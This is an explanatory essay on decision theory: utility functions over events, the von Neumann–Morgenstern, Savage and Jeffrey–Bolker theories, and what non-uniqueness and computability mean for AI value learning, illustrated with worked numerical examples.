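# Utility functions over events, and what it means to make one the target of value learning

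## Outcomes, events and the expected utility of an event

A utility function assigns numbers to possibilities to represent how an agent ranks them, with higher numbers for better possibilities. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choice under uncertainty, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the idea from them. Combined with probabilities, a utility function also gives a number to every event, such as "the train is late" or "the patient recovers", and these numbers rank events consistently from worse to better.

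Value learning is the design of AI systems that infer what to pursue from evidence, mostly about people, instead of relying on goals a programmer specified in advance. In the most ambitious form of value learning, the system looks for a utility function and then maximises it. This is a strange instruction because nobody can yet write that function down, and whether it makes sense depends first on what a utility function is.

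### Outcomes and events

An outcome is one of the mutually exclusive possibilities that an agent distinguishes. It need not describe the whole universe. For someone who is wondering whether to carry an umbrella, three outcomes may be enough: dry and unencumbered, dry but carrying an umbrella, and wet. The sample space is the set of all outcomes under consideration, and an event is any set of outcomes from it. An event occurs when the outcome that actually happens is one of its members. (The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory with preferences on events and no outcomes underneath, but the version with outcomes is easier to calculate with.)

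Write P(w) for the probability of an outcome w and u(w) for its utility. The probability of an event E, P(E), is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. The conditional probability P(w|E) is the probability of w given that E occurs. For an outcome inside E it equals P(w)/P(E), and for an outcome outside E it is zero. The expected utility of the event is then

U(E) = Σ u(w) P(w|E),

where the sum runs over the outcomes w in E. In words, it is the average utility of the outcomes in the event, and each outcome counts in proportion to how likely it is once the event has occurred. An event with probability zero has no expected utility, because the formula would divide by zero.

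Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and utilities 0, 1 and 2. The event "a or b" has probability 0.8. Given that it occurs, a has probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and b has probability 0.375, so the expected utility of the event is 0 × 0.625 + 1 × 0.375 = 0.375. Given "a or c", c has probability 0.2/0.7, so the expected utility is 2 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.571. The event "b or c" has an expected utility of 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4, and the whole sample space has an expected utility of 0.7.

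An agent can rank events even though she cannot bring most of them about. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2022) ranks events by expected utility conditional on the event, and offers two readings of what the ranking means. On the first, one event is more desirable than another if the agent would be happier to learn that it had happened. On the second, it is more desirable if she would pick it, supposing she could choose which of the two happened.

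In their example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal and cares only whether the answer is rejection, a request for revision or acceptance. She may still hope that the editor will be Alice rather than Bob, but only because acceptance is more likely with Alice. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let rejection, revision and acceptance have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let each editor be equally likely. The sample space has six outcomes, one for each pairing of an editor with an answer. If the chances of the three answers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under Alice and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under Bob, then the event "Alice handles the paper" has expected utility 0.9 and "Bob handles the paper" has 0.5.

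### Why utilities alone do not rank events

In Eve's case the utilities never changed, and the difference between the editors came entirely from the probabilities. The same thing happens with a, b and c. Keep the utilities at 0, 1 and 2 and change the probabilities to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Event | Expected utility with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Expected utility with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
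|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| a or b | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| a or c | 0.571 | 1.714 |
| a, b or c | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b or c | 1.4 | 1.667 |
| c | 2 | 2 |

With the first set of probabilities, b is better than "a or c". With the second set, the expected utility of "a or c" rises to about 1.714, which is higher than that of b. It is even higher than that of "b or c", although a is a worse outcome than b, because a makes up only a seventh of the probability of "a or c", while b makes up a third of the probability of "b or c". The better outcome c therefore has more weight in "a or c". Two agents with identical utilities can thus disagree about which of two events is better news without either being mistaken about what is worth having. Comparing events requires both a utility function and a probability function.

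Every event with positive probability has a single expected utility, so ranking events by expected utility is transitive: if E is at least as good as F and F is at least as good as G, then E is at least as good as G. The usual argument that transitivity matters is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C could start with A, swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. She would then have what she started with, minus the money, even though each swap followed her own preferences.

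The ranking has another property, more particular to events. If E and F are disjoint, meaning that they share no outcomes, then the expected utility of "E or F" always lies between that of E and that of F (or equals both, if they are equal). This follows from the definition, which for disjoint events gives

U(E or F) = [P(E)U(E) + P(F)U(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)].

That is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the two parts, so it can't be higher than both or lower than both. With the first set of probabilities, "a or b" has expected utility 0.375 and c has 2, and their union has 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. This bound can fail if the events aren't disjoint. For example, "a or b" has 0.375 and "a or c" has 0.571, but their union has 0.7, which is higher than both, because the bad outcome a is in both parts but counts only once in the union.

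### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far we have taken the utilities as given. The standard account of where they could come from derives them from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s, considered preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. They imposed four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity is the condition above, applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

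The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Theorems like this, which prove that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, are called representation theorems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses three holidays to illustrate how utilities are assigned. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose you are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The gambles you would accept measure how far apart the options are for you, which a ranking alone could not do.

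An event is, in effect, a lottery over its outcomes. With the first set of probabilities, "a or c" amounts to a 5/7 chance of a and a 2/7 chance of c. So if an agent satisfies the axioms, its preferences and probabilities together determine how it ranks events. Recovering utilities from a ranking of events is harder. Three outcomes give only seven non-empty events, which is too few to determine the spacing between the utilities. If the utility of c were 2.1 instead of 2, all seven would stay in the same order. Samet and Schmeidler solve this by assuming that the sample space can be divided into events with arbitrarily small probabilities. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) state that under this assumption, once the probability is fixed, the ranking of events determines the utilities as precisely as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does.

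The theorem doesn't prove that anyone has a utility function, because it assumes the axioms and people break them. The economist Maurice Allais made the best-known case against independence. In a draw from a hundred tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people often prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. But the second choice is the first with $2,400 taken off the same 66 tickets in both options, and by independence a change common to both options should make no difference. No utility function fits both preferences, at least as long as the outcomes are just sums of money, and many people who hold them see nothing irrational in doing so even after someone explains the conflict. Some people also doubt the completeness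 axiom.

### What the numbers mean

A utility function that satisfies the theorem is unique only up to positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves every comparison unchanged. If u becomes αu + β, with α greater than zero, then U(E) becomes αU(E) + β, because the conditional probabilities within E add up to one. For example, utilities of 3, 13 and 23 for a, b and c give the same comparisons as 0, 1 and 2. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of transformation.

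Changing the utilities in a way that preserves only the order of the outcomes can change which act has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with the umbrella example. Let the probability of rain be 0.6, and let the utilities be 10 for dry and unencumbered, 5 for dry with an umbrella, and 0 for wet. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4, so one should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so one should leave it. The answer changes because the spacing between the utilities changes. Leaving the umbrella gives a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, so in both cases its expected utility is 40% of the way up the scale from wet to unencumbered. Being dry with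 an umbrella is halfway up that scale in the first case but only a third of the way up in the second.

Only the relative spacing of utilities carries information. The zero point is arbitrary, so a utility of 0 does not mean "worthless". The unit is arbitrary too, which is a problem for adding up the utilities of several people. Two people with the same preferences over the three holidays, including the same indifference at 3/4, could have identical utility functions even if one would love Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad option. Deciding whose trip matters more requires a further assumption.

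An agent with a utility function is trying to get the outcomes it values, not to collect utility. *Utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that assigns utility 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. The agent prefers a 70% chance of chocolate (expected utility 5.6) to a sure vanilla (5), and a sure vanilla to a 50% chance of chocolate (4). The numbers summarise how it trades one flavour against another at various odds, and it would make the same choices among these options if chocolate had utility 8.1. Its behaviour can fit a utility function even if it doesn't store or represent the numbers anywhere.

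Some philosophers argue that an agent's choices can fit a utility function without the agent having that function. If we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, we can also attribute suitably odd beliefs to it and represent it as failing to do so. We cannot tell from its choices alone which representation is true. One reply is to stipulate that having the utilities just is having the preferences, but this makes the utility function a description and leaves open whether it explains anything.

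### Describing preferences and setting a target

*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. The case for it is that attempts to write down what we want tend to contain small errors that matter a great deal, while machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among very many. A system that had learned what people care about could also achieve it better than they do, whereas a system that only imitated them could not.

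The target of a value learning system is the function its designers want it to find and maximise. Calling this target "the human utility function" combines the claim that some function describes a person's preferences with the claim that an AI should maximise that function. We can partly test the first claim against the person's choices. The second is about what would be good to build, and no number of choices could establish it without some view about which choices should count.

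Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish these claims and reject both as general doctrines. Against the first, they argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values that a single number cannot capture, and that some of those values may not be comparable with one another. Against the second, they argue that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable, since a consistent sadist satisfies all four axioms. They propose aligning an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as the standards of a good assistant. The people affected would have to agree on those norms.

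A utility function can also exist without describing anybody's preferences. In the discussion under Shah's post, one participant suggested that people who doubt that humans have a true utility function could rank all the possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists if the ranking does. Another participant replied that "best" is a normative term here, and that he did not know how to turn it into anything one could check. That seems right, though it is more an objection to the definition's usefulness than to the function's existence.

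Researchers often move from one claim to the other without arguing for the step. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and rely on preferences as a stand-in. The sample probably exaggerates this somewhat, since it comes from papers that cite four well-known works largely about training AI systems on human preferences and feedback. Still, these are among the most cited papers in the field, and a system trained on people's preferences has them as its target whether or not anyone has argued that it should.

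## Ranking events directly: the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from lotteries, which have a stated probability for each outcome, but most real options don't come with stated probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to supply her own probability of bad weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different theory, in which the agent ranks events, including her own acts. His theory doesn't require outcomes.

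### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Savage distinguishes states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be that the agent can't control, such as rain. A consequence is something she cares about, such as a miserable wet stroll. An act assigns a consequence to every state, so strolling without an umbrella assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to no rain. If the agent's preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, then there is exactly one probability function P on the states, and a utility function u on the consequences that is unique up to positive affine transformation, such that she ranks each act f by

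U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) P(s),

where the sum runs over the states s. Beliefs attach to states and desires attach to consequences, and the preferences determine both.

To get this result, Savage needs the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform. One such act produces the miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that more careful descriptions make the problem worse. Lemonade is better on a hot weekend than on a cold one, so the consequence should be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then the agent has to rank an act that has this consequence in cold weather.

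Savage's states must also be independent of the acts. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use the length of her life as the state, because smoking affects it. She needs a substitute, such as how her body would react to smoking. To choose a suitable one, she must already know what she believes to be independent of her acts, but her beliefs were among the things Savage wanted to derive.

Jeffrey drops the three categories. "It rains", "I get wet" and "I take the umbrella" are all propositions, and the agent can have a degree of belief in each and a view about how welcome it would be. An act is a proposition that she can make true. The propositions are the theory's events, and they form a Boolean algebra, so if A and B are in it, then so are "A and B", "A or B" and "not A".

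Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the attraction of ranking events directly with one of Savage's own examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on how likely the swimmer is to drown. Broome accepts that in a practical problem one can often ignore such further possibilities and treat the swim as simply good. In principle, though, the value of almost anything depends on the probabilities of what might follow from it. Perhaps only a complete possible world, with every detail settled, has a value that doesn't depend on probabilities.

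### An algebra with no smallest events

Ethan Bolker, who proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, assumed that the algebra is complete and atomless. If a complete algebra contains a collection of mutually incompatible propositions, even an infinite one, it also contains the proposition that at least one of them is true. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom for preferences.) In an atomless algebra, every proposition other than the contradiction splits into two more specific ones, neither of which is a contradiction. For example, "I swim" splits into "I swim and get cramp" and "I swim and don't get cramp". The result of an irrelevant coin toss can always split a proposition further.

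An outcome would be a proposition that can't be split, and an atomless algebra has no such propositions. Complete worlds may still exist, but no proposition in the algebra picks out a single one, and the agent never has to evaluate one. The AI researcher Abram Demski later used this feature to argue that utility functions don't have to be defined in terms of complete worlds.

### The axioms

A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B that A is better, and A ~ B that they are equally good. A ∨ B means "A or B", A ∧ B means "A and B", and ⊥ is the contradiction, which is not ranked. Two events are disjoint if A ∧ B = ⊥. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theory to agents whose values change, using four axioms: ordering, averaging, impartiality and continuity.

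The ordering axiom combines completeness (for any events A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A) and transitivity (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). Transitivity rules out Eve, who is waiting for an answer from a journal, preferring Alice to Bob as her editor, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Alice. Completeness requires her to have a view about every pair of events, which is demanding when the algebra contains everything she can think of. She would have to compare, for example, two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking the other axioms.

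Averaging is the property of expected utility that a union of disjoint events lies between its parts. Here it is an assumption about preferences. For disjoint A and B,

if A ≻ B, then A ≻ A ∨ B ≻ B;
if A ~ B, then A ~ A ∨ B ~ B.

So if Eve prefers Alice to Bob, she can't think that "Alice or Bob" is better news than "Alice". The axiom also excludes events with probability zero. If B had no chance of happening, then "A or B" would be as good as A, but averaging makes it strictly worse whenever B is worse than A. Bolker answered that an agent can leave such events out of her algebra.

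Averaging resembles the independence axiom but is much weaker. Independence applies to mixtures of two lotteries in any proportion, whereas averaging applies only to the union of A and B, with the probabilities they already have. Averaging also doesn't directly conflict with the preferences Allais described. An agent with those preferences can still satisfy the theory, as long as she values the same sum of money differently in different lotteries. For example, she might be more upset at winning nothing if she had turned down a certain $2,400.

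Impartiality is harder to grasp. Let A and B be disjoint and equally good. If

A ∨ C ~ B ∨ C

for some event C that is disjoint from both and not equally good, then A ∨ D ~ B ∨ D for every event D that is disjoint from both.

Suppose Eve doesn't care whether a rejection comes on Monday or on Tuesday. Let A be "rejected on Monday", B "rejected on Tuesday" and C "accepted", with utility 0 for a rejection and 2 for an acceptance. If Eve assigns all three probability 0.2, then "A or C" and "B or C" both have expected utility 1. If she instead assigns the Monday rejection probability 0.3 and the Tuesday rejection 0.1, then "A or C" has expected utility 0.8 and "B or C" has about 1.33. The more probable rejection gets more weight when combined with C, so "A or C" is worse news than "B or C". We can therefore find out whether Eve thinks the two rejections are equally probable, without asking her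 about probabilities, by asking whether she is indifferent between "rejected on Monday or accepted" and "rejected on Tuesday or accepted".

Impartiality guarantees that this test gives the same answer whichever third event we use. Without it, Eve could be indifferent between the two unions when the third event is an acceptance, but prefer the union with the Tuesday rejection when the third event is a request for revision. The two rejections would then be equally probable by one test but not by the other.

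The argument for the axiom looks circular, because the test relies on a union's utility being an average weighted by probability, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. Jeffrey admitted as much: "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome replies that Savage has a similar problem. Savage tests whether two events are equally probable by staking a prize on each, and he has to assume that the answer doesn't depend on the prize. One can also defend impartiality by assuming only that Eve wants better chances of better things, which is less than the full theory assumes. If she thought the Monday rejection likelier, she would prefer to hear "rejected on Tuesday or accepted", because it leaves her a better chance of acceptance.

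Continuity concerns infinite sequences. Suppose that each of the events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on implies the next, and let A* be the event that at least one of them occurs. The axiom is that

if B ≻ A* ≻ C, then from some n onwards B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C.

For example, let Aₙ be "the answer arrives within n days", so that A* is "the answer arrives eventually". Eve can't rank "eventually" above C while she ranks every deadline, however distant, below C. (London and Mohseni print the condition with weak preferences, but it needs strict ones. If B were exactly as good as A*, every Aₙ could be slightly better than B.)

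### Bolker's theorem

Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, supplied the mathematics. If an agent's preferences on a complete atomless algebra satisfy the axioms, then there are a probability function P and a function v such that she ranks events by

U(A) = v(A)/P(A).

v can be negative, but otherwise it behaves like a probability. For disjoint events, v(A ∨ B) = v(A) + v(B). We can think of v(A) as A's contribution to the total expected utility, and of U(A) as that contribution per unit of probability. For the outcomes a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and utilities 0, 1 and 2, the contributions are 0, 0.3 and 0.4. The event "b or c" contributes 0.7 and has probability 0.5, so its expected utility is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, as we found before.

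The proof uses impartiality to show that a single probability function lies behind all the comparisons. For any number x, the quantity x P(A) − v(A) is additive over disjoint events, increases with x, and equals zero exactly when x is U(A). Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging, with some continuity assumptions, already guarantees some function of x and A with these properties. Adding impartiality guarantees that the function has the form x P(A) − v(A), which is necessary for the comparisons to share one probability function.

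Since v is additive, the expected utility of an event doesn't depend on how we divide it up. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. The formula for evaluating A through the partition is

Σ U(A ∧ Sᵢ) P(Sᵢ|A),

where we skip any Sᵢ that is incompatible with A. Each term is v(A ∧ Sᵢ)/P(A ∧ Sᵢ) multiplied by P(A ∧ Sᵢ)/P(A), so the term equals v(A ∧ Sᵢ)/P(A). The contributions v(A ∧ Sᵢ) add up to v(A), and the sum is therefore v(A)/P(A) = U(A), whatever the partition. With a, b and c, dividing the whole space into a and "b or c" gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Dividing it into b and "a or c" gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.571, which is also 0.7 apart from rounding.

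In Jeffrey's theory, a rough description of a decision gives the same expected utility as a fine one, because the utility of "I stroll without an umbrella and it stays dry" is already an average over everything else that might happen on the walk. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, regards this property as something every reasonable theory of choice must have. Savage's formula is only guaranteed to give the right answer when the consequences settle everything the agent cares about, and nobody describes a real decision in that much detail.

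### Different probabilities, same ranking

Savage's theorem gives one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation. Bolker's theorem gives less. Suppose that P and U represent an agent's ranking. Then P′ and U′ represent the same ranking if and only if there are numbers α, β, γ and δ such that

P′ = P(γU + δ) and U′ = (αU + β)/(γU + δ),

where αδ − βγ is positive, and where γU + δ is positive for every event and equal to 1 for the whole space. The condition on αδ − βγ makes U′ rise whenever U rises, so that the order of the events stays the same. The conditions on γU + δ keep the probabilities positive and make them add up to one. If γ is 0, then δ must be 1, the probabilities stay as they were, and the change in utility is an ordinary positive affine transformation. Every other value of γ changes the probabilities.

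Take the three outcomes again, and let α = 1, β = 0, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.65. The whole space has expected utility 0.7, and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.65 = 1, as the theorem requires. For the outcomes a, b and c, γU + δ is 0.65, 1.15 and 1.65. Multiplying the old probabilities by these numbers gives the new ones, and dividing the old utilities by them gives the new utilities. The same rule works for the unions:

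| Event | Old probability | Old expected utility | New probability | New expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| a or b | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.67 | 0.448 |
| a or c | 0.7 | 0.571 | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| a, b or c | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.3 | 1 | 0.345 | 0.870 |
| b or c | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.675 | 1.037 |
| c | 0.2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.212 |

The events are in the same order in both utility columns, but b has replaced a as the most likely outcome. An agent with the new numbers is more optimistic, because every event better than the whole space has become more probable and every event worse than it less probable. She also sees less difference between b and c. These changes in probability and utility cancel exactly in every comparison of events.

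With these utilities, γ can take any value between about −0.77 and 1.43, and over that range the probability of a varies from just above 0 to just below 0.77. The same ranking therefore fits both an agent who thinks a is almost impossible and one who thinks a is by far the most likely outcome.

A space with three outcomes can only illustrate the theorem, which is about atomless algebras. The ranking of its seven events also fits many pairs of functions that the formula doesn't produce. For instance, we saw that the utility of c could be 2.1 with the probabilities unchanged. An atomless algebra has infinitely many events to compare, and those comparisons eliminate every pair except the ones the formula produces.

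They can't eliminate any more than that, and splitting a shows why. Let R be the part of a in which an irrelevant spinner stops on red, with two fifths of a's probability and the same utility as a. Then "R or c" is as good as b. With the old numbers, this is because R and c each have probability 0.2 and b is halfway between a and c in utility. With the new numbers, R has probability 0.13 and c has 0.33, so c makes up about 72% of the union, but b's utility is now about 72% of the way from a's to c's. The agent's indifference fits both sets of numbers, and so will anything else she tells us about how she ranks events.

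A gamble would distinguish the two accounts. Suppose someone offers to toss a fair coin and bring about c on heads and a on tails. Heads has probability one half in both accounts, since an event that is neither good nor bad news keeps its probability under the transformation. The gamble's expected utility is 1 with the old numbers, the same as b's, but about 0.606 with the new numbers, well below b's 0.870.

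Savage's theory and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem get tighter results by using preferences about gambles like this one. But the gamble may be impossible. If c is fine weather tomorrow, no coin toss can bring it about, so to rank the gamble an agent would have to imagine a world with different causes. Jeffrey's theory loses uniqueness by doing without such gambles, but it lets the agent keep her actual beliefs about what causes what, which Jeffrey thought was its main advantage.

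### Can we separate what an agent wants from what she believes?

So even a complete and consistent ranking of events may not be enough to determine what an agent values. Part of what looks like strong desire could be pessimism, or vice versa. The rival probability functions also disagree about which events are more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cite a result of the mathematician Cesáreo Villegas, which implies that any two different probability functions on an algebra like Bolker's rank some pair of events in opposite orders.

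This bears on an idea many people find natural, that we should respect what people want without adopting their mistakes about the facts. Some welfare economists have proposed this for governments as the *ex post* approach, in which a government defers to people's preferences about how things turn out but uses its own probabilities to choose policies. Broome once supported this approach, but later objected that it needs outcomes whose value to a person doesn't depend on her beliefs, and an atomless algebra has none. He calls the objection strong but not necessarily conclusive, since complete possible worlds might serve as the outcomes.

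A value learner that saw only a person's ranking of events would have the same difficulty, because all the pairs P′ and U′ would fit its data equally well. It could use any of them to predict which of two events she would be happier to learn about. The choice would matter if the learner could change the probabilities of events, because it could then offer something like the coin toss between a and c, and the pairs disagree about whether that toss is as good as b.

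Economists have traditionally wanted to infer people's beliefs from their preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that non-uniqueness may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Joyce thinks the theory is right and that it is a mistake to expect preferences to determine all of a person's beliefs. If they did, he argues, someone with mild desires could not have an opinion about whether a very good event is more likely than a very bad one until she came to care more. His example is a Buddhist who has extinguished every desire and can still think some events unlikely. I find it hard to see how anyone could reject that example without denying that such a person has beliefs.

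### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

London and Mohseni list three additions, any one of which makes the probabilities unique: unbounded utilities, comparative judgments of probability, and judgments that two events are equally probable.

Suppose utilities are unbounded in both directions, so that for any number some event has a higher utility and some event has a lower one. Then γU + δ can be positive for every event only if γ is 0, and the probabilities can't change. Utilities that are unbounded in only one direction aren't enough, because a suitable transformation makes them bounded. Joyce doubts that anyone should have preferences that are unbounded in both directions. Such preferences allow a version of the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with ever larger prizes at ever smaller odds whose expected utility is infinite. Broome answers that nobody can construct the game in Jeffrey's theory,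 because events have their own probabilities and can't be given chosen odds. But he also notes that we have no intuitive account of what unbounded preferences are like. They have no best or worst event, but the same is true of some bounded preferences. It would be hard to tell whether an actual person had unbounded ones.

Comparative judgments are more practical. In the example, an agent who says that a is more likely than b rules out every γ above about 0.45, including the 0.5 we used. If she says that a is as likely as "b or c", then γ must be 0, and only the original probabilities remain. Joyce generalizes this by adding a second ranking, of how confident the agent is in each event. This ranking must obey axioms such as transitivity and the rule that adding the same disjoint event to both sides of a comparison leaves it unchanged. Further conditions connect the two rankings. For example,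 if Z is better than both X and Y, and X is at least as good as Y, but "X or Z" is worse than "Y or Z", then the agent must be more confident of X than of Y, because X lowers the average more despite being no worse than Y. Joyce proves that, under these conditions, exactly one probability function fits both rankings.

The philosopher Richard Bradley gets uniqueness differently, by adding conditional propositions ("if X, then Y") to the algebra. Joyce objects that this assumes too much about which propositions exist, because for any X and Y there must be some Z such that the agent is indifferent between X and "Y and Z". If X is a disaster and Y is a triumph, it isn't obvious that any such Z exists. Joyce makes a similar complaint about Savage's theory, so in his view the older theories also get their unique probabilities from implausible assumptions. It seems better to ask people directly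 how likely they think things are, although this gives up on deriving beliefs from preferences alone.

### Good news and good choices

The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory is that it confuses evidence with causes. Broome uses a prisoner's dilemma against your twin. If you both act nice, you each get 5, and if you both act nasty, you each get 1. If only one of you acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You can't influence your twin, but suppose you think so alike that, whatever you do, there is a 90% chance she does the same. Then "I act nice" has expected utility 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet whatever she does, you would get more by acting nasty, and most people conclude that a purely self-interested player should do so.

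Broome replies that the objection applies to a theory of decision, and that Jeffrey's theory is sound as a theory of valuation. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would be right to be pleased, because your twin would probably act nice too. This is a legitimate sense in which one event is better than another, even if it doesn't settle what to do. Joyce, who thinks that choices should depend on what acts cause, keeps Jeffrey's formula but changes the probabilities in it. He uses the probability of each result on the supposition that you act, rather than its probability given the news that you act, so your choice no longer counts as evidence about your twin.

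Another objection is that, since acts are events, the agent has to assign probabilities to what she herself will do, as if she were looking at her own options from the outside. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1991 that such probabilities can't be sensibly interpreted. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. The event "I take it or leave it" has 4.7 if she is 70% likely to take it, but it may be unclear what the 70% means to her while she is still deciding.

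Comparing two acts doesn't require the probability that the agent will perform either one. The expected utility of taking the umbrella depends only on how likely the various results are given that she takes it, because the probability that she will take it cancels out. That probability matters only when the event is a union of acts, or when acts and other events occur together. But the axioms require the agent to rank such unions, so Levi's objection still applies to Bolker's theorem. A related problem is that averaging excludes events with probability zero, so an agent who is certain that she won't leave the umbrella at home can no longer rank leaving it.

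The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Joyce and Włodek Rabinowicz argued in reply to Levi in 2002 that these probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them. London and Mohseni have a more specific use for them. Someone who decides to share an orange may not yet have considered who gets the peel and who gets the fruit, so she needs a probability for each way of sharing it to evaluate "we share it".

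## A button that may never be pressed: utility without complete worlds

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can rank events without evaluating a complete world. Some people who work on AI instead start with complete worlds and a utility function that a program could compute for each of them. Demski (2020) calls this view reductive utility and argues against it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He had met it mainly in conversation and concedes that he may be attacking a straw man, though he expects that many people hold at least parts of it.

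### Reductive utility

Reductive utility makes three assumptions:

- An outcome is a physical configuration of the whole universe, such as a complete list of where every particle is and how it is moving.
- A rational agent's preferences are a utility function on these configurations.
- The utility function is computable, meaning that a program can work out its value for any configuration to any accuracy we ask for.

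Demski rejects the physical starting point because an agent has beliefs about whatever it can think about, and it infers quarks, as well as chairs, from what it perceives. However detailed its description of a situation, there may always be something to add. So he takes events as basic, as Jeffrey did.

If utility depended only on the physical configuration, an agent that knew the configuration could have no doubt about how good it was. That would leave no room for uncertainty about moral questions, unless the answers follow from the physical facts. The utility function would also have to include a way to identify whatever the agent cares about from the particles, such as a detector for beauty or consciousness. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

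The argument for requiring a utility function to be computable is that an agent has to use it, and it is hard to see how an agent could use a function it can't evaluate. A commenter on the post replied that people do this all the time. A general, for example, can tell that a manoeuvre improves his side's chances without calculating the probability of winning the war. Demski answered that programs such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, also rely on quick estimates, but learn them from finished games whose results a program can compute. Demski himself objects to the requirement because it rules out preferences that seem reasonable.

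### The button

Suppose an agent can press a button once, on any day, and the days go on forever. The utility is 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day.

No program can compute this utility. Such a program would take a history and a margin of error, read as many digits of the history as it needed, print a number within that margin of the utility, and stop. Given the history that contains only 0s and a margin of 1, it would have to print a number within 1 of −10 after reading finitely many digits, say a thousand. Given a history with a thousand 0s followed by a 1, and the same margin, it would read the same thousand digits and print the same number, but the correct answer is 10.

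A utility over an endless string can be computable, but only if it depends very little on the distant future. If pressing the button were worth 10 on day 1, 5 on day 2, 2.5 on day 3 and so on, with 0 for never pressing, then after ten days without a press at most 10/1024 would still be at stake. A program could print 0 and be within 0.01 of the true utility. Without this shrinking reward, the utility can't be computed, because the value of an unpressed button depends entirely on the distant future.

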